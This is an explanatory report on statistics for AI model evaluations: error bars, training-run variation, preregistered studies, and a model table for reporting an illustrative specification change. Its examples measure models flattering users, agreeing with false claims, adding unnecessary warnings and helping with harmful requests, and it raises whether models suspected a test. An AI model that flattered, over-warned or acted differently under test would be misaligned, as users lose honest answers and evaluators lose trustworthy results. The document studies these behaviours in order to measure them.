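Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score, plus the number of groups if the questions are related. For a comparison, Miller also recommends reporting the paired difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. In Miller's invented example, the model Dreadnought beats Galleon on two tests out of three, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, but the paired intervals show that only Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third test is significant. These statistics account for noise from questions and answers, but not from training.

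NIST demonstrated the statistical models in its 2026 publication on 22 leading AI models, which it accessed through their providers' online interfaces. An interface normally gives access to one trained copy of a model, so such data can't show how much a retrained copy would differ. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST also announced a draft guide to running automated tests, which was open for comment until March 2026.

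The most detailed checklist for company reports is probably the one that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It is for tests of whether a model could help somebody misuse chemical or biological agents. They ask developers to report:

- the exact version of the model
- the number of questions and an example
- whether they compared an automated judge with people
- uncertainty measures and the number of evaluation runs
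- what evidence would overturn their conclusions, and whether they registered this in advance.

These evaluation runs are repeated tests, and the checklist has no item about repeating the training. That omission is reasonable for the checklist's purpose, since any danger comes from the model the company releases. But it is a serious gap if a developer uses the checklist to support a claim about a specification.

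Conference checklists are broader, because many conference papers are about training methods. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars include, such as random starting weights. An author can comply by stating that the error bars leave out variation from training.

Government guidance is more general. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating the purpose of a test and documenting its methods. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. Even the summary *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes variability to sampling, hardware, test environments and evaluation procedures, and does not mention training.

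### Standard errors or 95% intervals

Readers can easily misinterpret the error bars that companies publish. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that most of the bars in recent charts extend one standard error each way. With plenty of data, such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, but people tend to assume it almost certainly does. The only report Arawjo found that used 95% intervals was from METR, a research group that tests AI models.

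Some error bars aren't clearly labelled. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and points out that these could be standard errors or confidence intervals. The phrase "within problems" also suggests that the bars include only the variation among repeated answers to each question. If so, they leave out variation from the choice of questions and from the training run.

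The choice of bar matters even more when each observation is a training run. Instead of the usual 1.96 standard errors each way, a 95% interval for an average extends 2.3 with ten runs, 3.2 with four, 4.3 with three and 12.7 with two. The eight illustrative models from the earlier t-test, four per specification, show the effect:

| | Average flattery rate | One standard error each way | 95% interval |
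|---|---|---|---|
| Specification A | 20.9% | 19.8% to 22.0% | 17.4% to 24.4% |
| Specification B | 17.6% | 16.8% to 18.4% | 15.0% to 20.2% |

A chart with the shorter bars would show a clear gap between the specifications, and most readers would conclude that B is better. The longer bars overlap by almost 3 points, and the p-value is 0.053.

Longer bars can cause the opposite mistake, making a significant difference look insignificant. When two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, as Arawjo notes, so a difference can be significant even when the bars overlap a little. The developer can avoid both mistakes by plotting the difference itself, here 3.3 points with an interval of −0.1 to 6.7, and stating what the interval includes.

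### Two preregistered studies

Preregistration lets readers check whether the developer picked the reported result from several, which an interval can't show. Two of the 2026 studies that measured run-to-run variation were preregistered.

Before each experiment, Chang and colleagues recorded a prediction, a main measurement and a rule for interpreting the result. Several predictions failed. They had expected a model's pretraining text to influence which harmful requests it fails on at least as much as the pretraining seed does, but the seed had more influence. They had also expected models from one pretraining run to stay alike after fine-tuning on different safety data. If the correlation fell below a set level, they planned to limit their main claim to models with the same safety data. It fell below that level, and they limited the claim. Without the plan, they could have presented the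 same result as a minor exception.

They also list 11 changes they made to the plan and 11 analyses they chose after seeing data. In one planned analysis, they counted how often two models differed in which of two kinds of prompt was more effective. Among pairs of prompts with similar success rates, such differences were 3.1 times as common between models from different pretraining runs as between models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They then realised that their grouping of the prompts had inflated this ratio. A better grouping gave 1.5, below the 2 they had predicted. Preregistration didn't prevent the poor choice of grouping, but readers can see both results and know which came first.

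Registering a plan also does not guarantee that researchers will follow it. Chang and colleagues had planned to stop and diagnose the problem if a check of their fine-tuning failed. The check did fail, and they disclose that they began training some of the models before they had found the cause.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos preregistered a round of reinforcement learning on one of their Greek reasoning models. They trained four versions from the same starting model, with the same data and seed. Three had different combinations of rewards, and the fourth had random rewards as a control. The rules prevented two claims:

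- Accuracy rose from 73.7% to about 77% in all three rewarded versions. The plan ruled out counting any change smaller than the 7.7-point range they had seen between seeds, so they claimed no gain.
- One version had an extra reward for obeying an instruction to reason in English about a Greek question. Compliance rose from 44.8% to 53.9%. They had decided to call the behaviour "trainable" only if compliance rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%, so they say only that it responds to reward.

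The plan allowed a third claim. The starting model left out the requested answer line on 24.1% of questions, compared with 22.1% for the version with random rewards and 2.5% to 5.6% for the other rewarded versions. If the random-reward version had improved as much as the others, the rules would have required withdrawing the claim.

Each combination of rewards had only one run, and preregistration doesn't reduce the effect of luck in training. In earlier fine-tuning runs, the share of missing answer lines ranged from 3% to 41% between seeds. The reinforcement learning runs probably vary less, because they all began from the same fine-tuned model. All three rewarded versions also improved by about 20 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The 9.1-point rise in compliance is less certain, because only one version had the extra reward.

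### When repeated training costs too much

The main objection to all this is that nobody can afford to train a frontier model several times. Even moderately sized models are expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 processor-hours. A company under commercial pressure is unlikely to pay to train a far larger model ten times to find out whether a 3-point change is real.

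Both variants usually share a base model, in which case the developer needs to repeat only the fine-tuning. Each of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's reinforcement learning runs, on a model with 36 billion parameters, took about 78 processor-hours. Fine-tuning at a large company can involve far more reinforcement learning, so repeating it can take much more compute, but the developer can still start each repeat from the last checkpoint that the specification hasn't affected.

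Repeatedly fine-tuning one base model can't support a claim about other base models. Chang and colleagues calculated how precisely different designs estimate the average failure rate for one body of pretraining text. With one base model, increasing the fine-tuning runs from one to four lowered the standard error only from 3.4 to 2.9 points. Fine-tuning three base models once each lowered it to 2.0.

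A second option is to measure run-to-run variation on smaller models and assume that the large one varies as much. This is useful for planning but risky as evidence, because the spread in the refusal study didn't change steadily with model size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured their spread on one family of models, and say that applying it to the other families is an assumption. A developer with only one run per specification could instead report how much run-to-run variation would overturn the result. With the testing noise of the illustrative pair, a 10-point reduction would remain significant unless the run-to-run standard deviation exceeded 3.4 points. Readers could then compare this threshold with the standard deviations of 2.1 and 4.4 points found in the refusal and Greek studies.

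The developer can also make a narrower claim, such as "Model B flatters users less often than model A". Supporting it requires no retraining, only enough questions, answers and wordings, and a judge that treats both models alike. This claim matters most to users, but the developer can't decide from it whether to keep the new passage in the next specification.

A company could reasonably combine these, with a few repeated fine-tuning runs for important revisions and the narrower claim for everything else.

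### The illustrative result, reported twice

A developer could announce the invented result like this:

> Our new specification reduces flattery by 15%. Changes in other behaviours were within error bars.

The 15% is the relative drop from 20% to 17%, and it sounds larger than the absolute drop of 3 percentage points. Readers can't tell how many models or questions the result was based on, what the error bars include, or how many other behaviours the developer tested.

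Suppose the developer had planned four training runs per specification from the start. The next table is a full report of the result, and its first column lists what such a report should contain. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | Training on specification B instead of A lowers the flattery rate of models built on this base model. |
| Difference between the recipes | The passage on flattery and the conversations written from it. The number of conversations and tokens is the same. |
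| Plan registered before training | Four runs per specification, with flattery as the main outcome. If runs vary by 2.1 points, this gives a 36% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference. |
| Definition and test | A reply is flattering if it praises a plan more than the plan deserves. 500 requests for an opinion, one answer each, at the temperature users get. The questions, replies and scores are public. |
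| Result of every run | A: 20.0%, 22.4%, 18.2%, 23.0%. B: 17.0%, 15.6%, 18.6%, 19.2%. |
| Difference and 95% interval | 3.3 points, from −0.5 to 7.1. The interval includes variation from training, answers and questions. |
| Other wordings | Across eight wordings, the gap between the first two models ranged from −2 to 7 points, with an average of 3. |
| Judge | Model, version and full instruction. People labelled 250 replies per specification without knowing their source. The judge wrongly marked 5% of frank replies and missed 20% of flattering ones for both specifications. The corrected difference is 4.4 points, from −3.0 to 11.8. |
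| Declined questions | None. All eight models gave an opinion every time. |
| Other behaviours tested | Nine. After Holm's correction, models trained on B agree with false claims less often and add unnecessary warnings more often. They also helped with harmful requests more often (p = 0.041, uncorrected), so more runs are under way. |
| Not tested | A placebo specification, other base models, and whether the models suspected a test. |

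The announcement would then have to be more modest:

> Models trained on our new specification flattered users on 17.6% of test questions, compared with 20.9% for models trained on the old one. With four training runs per specification, we can't rule out that the new specification made no difference.

The developer could still reasonably prefer specification B, since the best estimate favours it and the new passage is easy to keep. But before releasing a model trained on B, the developer should find out whether the increase in help with harmful requests is real.
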